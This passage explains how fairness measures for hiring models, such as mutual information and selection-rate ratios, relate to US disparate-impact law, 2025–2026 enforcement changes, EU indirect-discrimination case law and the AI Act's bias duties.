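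That figure applies only to this firm, as a comparison with two others shows. All three have groups of equal size.

| Selection rates (A / B) | Parity gap | Ratio | Mutual information | Meets four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 20 points | 0.67 | 0.029 bits | No |
| 6% / 4% | 2 points | 0.67 | 0.0015 bits | No |
| 88% / 72% | 16 points | 0.82 | 0.030 bits | Yes |

The second firm has the same ratio as the first, with about a twentieth of the mutual information. The third has slightly more mutual information than the first, yet it passes. No fixed limit on mutual information can therefore reproduce the four-fifths rule. One reason is that the rule compares only selection rates, while mutual information stays the same if "selected" and "rejected" swap places. The third firm rejects 28% of group B and 12% of group A, but the rule does not compare those rates.

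The rule also has exceptions. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, a larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller one may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. Mutual information can be used to test statistical significance. Multiplying it, in nats, by twice the number of applicants gives a standard test statistic, G. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, a G above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

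The hiring firm's 1,000 applicants give a G of about 40. If the second firm also had 1,000 applicants, it would have selected 30 people from A and 20 from B, and G would be 2.1, so chance could easily explain the difference. With 10,000 applicants and the same rates, G would be 21. But a statistically significant difference can be small. Selection rates of 51% and 49% among 100,000 applicants also give a G of 40, although the ratio between them is 0.96.

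### From a disparity to liability

Once an applicant has shown a disparity, most of the case is still to come. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the three steps in the statute, which Congress amended in 1991:

1. The applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
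2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Even the first step of a disparate impact claim requires more than dependence between outcome and group. In Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989), an Alaskan salmon cannery had mostly nonwhite workers in its cannery jobs and mostly white workers in its other jobs. Mutual information between race and type of job would have been high. The Supreme Court held that these statistics were not enough, because the workers had to identify the specific practices that caused the imbalance. Congress later reversed the Court's rule on who must prove the business justification but kept the requirement to show causation. A firm whose applicants came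 through a discriminatory recruitment agency could rely on that requirement.

At the second step, the hiring firm would cite its work trial results. Of the people the firm selected, 84% passed, compared with 60% of all applicants. The Guidelines call for this kind of evidence, known as validation. Validation resembles conditioning on a legitimate qualification, except that the employer also has to defend the qualification. If supervisors marked group B harshly, a model's success in predicting their marks is weak evidence that it predicts good work.

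The third step concerns other models the firm could have used. Suppose that dropping addresses from the inputs gives a model that selects 275 people from A and 225 from B, and that 420 of them pass the trial, as many as before. The ratio of selection rates rises to 0.82, so an applicant could offer this model as an alternative. It would violate separation, however. If 250 of the 420 came from A and 170 from B, the model would select 62.5% of the people in A who passed and 85% of those in B. Training with a mutual information penalty at several strengths is one way to search for such alternatives. A small reduction in mutual information that leaves accuracy unchanged is more useful here than reducing it to zero with a large loss of accuracy.

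Equal final selection rates do not always protect an employer from liability. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. From those who passed, the state promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held that this result was no defence against a claim by Black candidates whom the test had eliminated. An employer can therefore be liable for an earlier stage even when I(Ŷ;S) is low for the final decision.

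### Ricci v. DeStefano and adjustments by group

A firm that equalises its selection rates in advance to avoid the inquiry may face a claim of disparate treatment. The leading case is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, used written exams to decide promotions. On the captains' exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and the same share of Hispanic candidates. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit, and firefighters who had done well sued.

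The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, holding that an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact before it takes race-based action to avoid that liability. The ratio of 0.59 was well below four-fifths, but it was not enough to meet this standard because the city lacked strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid alternative. An employer that discards or changes decisions just because I(Ŷ;S) is high would be in much the same position as New Haven.

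Hiring law is a more direct obstacle to using separate thresholds for each group. Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which state employment services reported applicants' results on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group. Taking the top 40% by such percentiles selects 40% of every group, which is how the most accurate methods reach independence. The Department of Labor gave up the practice after the ban. A model's score might not count as a "test", but relying on that would be a considerable risk for a firm. The prejudice remover has the same problem because it uses separate weights for each group.

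The law is less clear about a model that uses S during training but not when making decisions. Under Ricci, employers may consider how to design a test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity, as long as they do so before giving it. Choosing between candidate models before using any of them looks more like designing a test than like discarding its results, since no applicant has a result yet.

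The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, arguing that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. On that reading, a penalty on mutual information with race is suspect wherever it is used, because its purpose is to alter that balance. But the Office relies on a 2026 voting-rights case about government decisions and a dissent from a refusal to hear a case, which are weak support for applying this view to a private employer's choice of training method.

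### US changes in 2025 and 2026

The executive branch has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Taft's *Executive Order 14281*). Under the order, agencies must make such enforcement a low priority and review pending cases, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). Agencies have since changed their rules in several areas.

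| Area | Change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Federal funding (Title VI) | Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules on 10 December 2025 | Claims of intentional discrimination |
| Credit (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from 21 July 2026 | State laws; housing law for mortgages |
| Housing (Fair Housing Act) | Housing department proposed repealing its rule on 14 January 2026 | Supreme Court precedent from 2015 |
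| Employment (Title VII) | Justice Department called the EEOC's approach unconstitutional on 9 June 2026 | The statute and private lawsuits |

The change for federal funding goes furthest. The statute covers only intentional discrimination, and a 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped private plaintiffs from suing under the disparate impact rules, so those rules depended on agencies for enforcement. The Justice Department (2025) repealed its rules, effective on the day of publication. The Department of Transportation has adopted a matching rule, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported in July that schools' policies would now count as discriminatory only if the discrimination was intentional.

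For credit, the CFPB's amendments to Regulation B expressly eliminate the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The bureau's summary, reproduced in Congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), describes the amendments as clarifying what the statute requires. Consumer lawyers dispute that reading, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* mentions a lawsuit in the District of Columbia that seeks to overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that mortgage lenders gain less from the rule than credit card companies or car lenders, because the Fair Housing Act still applies to home loans.

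The housing department, HUD (2026), proposed repealing a 2013 rule that set out how to decide disparate impact claims under that Act. The proposal was still pending in late April, when *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) described how repeal would leave courts to decide these claims without guidance from the agency's rules. Courts would still have to recognize the claims, because the Supreme Court held in Inclusive Communities (2015) that the Act permits them, with safeguards against liability based on statistics alone.

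Employment law matters most for the hiring firm. The June opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel answered a question from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The office reads disparate impact as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. On its reading, an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and similar requirements are presumptively job-related. An alternative practice must work just as well, including on cost. Equal selection rates would plainly fail that standard in the earlier example, where they lost the firm 20 successful workers.

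Its main argument is about incentives. Nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than others, so if disparities are expensive to defend, employers will be tempted to balance their workforce by race. Ricci shows that this can happen. The argument fits less well with Griggs, where the employer lost even though it was found to have no discriminatory intent. The office answers that there was at least a serious risk that the employer intended to discriminate, since it had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That account may be accurate, but the Court in Griggs said that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

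The opinion does not change Title VII. It binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and workers can still bring their own lawsuits, as Zheliabovskii (2026) also notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. The Guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule were still in effect in June, but the EEOC announced plans in July to rescind them. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, it has since sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. If the EEOC rescinds the rule, courts could still compare selection rates, because the statute requires proof of a disparate impact and sets no threshold.

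Employers have also lost some protection for voluntary corrections. On 29 June, the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on the guidelines as a defence to a discrimination claim. A firm that equalises selection rates by group is therefore more exposed to such claims than it was a year ago, while one that ignores a large disparity can still face a private lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how the opinion complicates decisions about whether to keep testing hiring tools for bias.

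State law is another reason to keep testing. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in employment, lending, housing, education and healthcare, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). Under the 2025 order, the US attorney general is to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, so these protections may face a challenge too. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues that state protections matter more as automated screening spreads. She thinks the law's central question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and that this question applies unchanged to AI.

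### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

European Union directives similarly distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and employers can justify it only in narrow circumstances. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify such a practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Whether it is necessary depends partly on whether less discriminatory alternatives exist, so this test covers roughly what US law divides between its second and third steps.

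EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule for deciding when a disadvantage is large enough. In Seymour-Smith (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that required workers to have two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. When the rule began, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought this difference did not appear large enough on its face, but said a smaller disparity could be enough if it persisted over a long period. Measuring mutual information only once would not show whether a disparity had persisted.

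Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which includes dismantling existing disadvantages. A model that perfectly reproduces unequal records satisfies separation and sufficiency but violates independence, so they call the first two criteria "bias preserving" and independence "bias transforming". They conclude that a firm should have to justify choosing a bias-preserving criterion, because it treats existing disadvantages as a neutral starting point.

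This is the best legal argument for paying attention to I(Ŷ;S), and it applies directly to the hiring firm, whose defence is that it satisfies separation. But the argument concerns the law's purpose, and the justification test still allows unequal selection rates when a firm has good reasons for them. Wachter and colleagues favour a measure called conditional demographic disparity, and do not recommend strict independence as a legal standard. Their measure looks at people who are alike in some legitimate respect and compares a group's share of those rejected with its share of those accepted.

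Group B makes up 60% of the people the hiring firm rejected and 40% of those it selected, which shows a disparity. Among applicants who passed the work trial, B makes up a third of those rejected and a third of those selected. If the trial is the permitted condition, the disparity disappears, and the measure tolerates harsh marking as much as separation does. Whether conditional parity preserves bias depends on the condition, so the two kinds of criteria are less distinct than their labels make them seem.

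EU law limits how far decisions can be adjusted by group. In Kalanke (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in Marschall, it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to consider each candidate individually and could set the preference aside. A fixed lower threshold for one group looks more like the Bremen rule than the preference in Marschall.

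### Bias checks under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most tools for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Providers must examine training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act doesn't name a fairness criterion or set a limit on parity gaps or mutual information, so the directives still determine which disparities are unlawful.

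These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The directives on discrimination apply in the meantime.

Measuring I(Ŷ;S) requires knowing S, and European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Under an exception in the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems may use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The European Commission's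 Digital Omnibus proposal sought to extend the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Sex and age are not classed as sensitive data, so a firm can check for dependence on either under the ordinary data protection rules.
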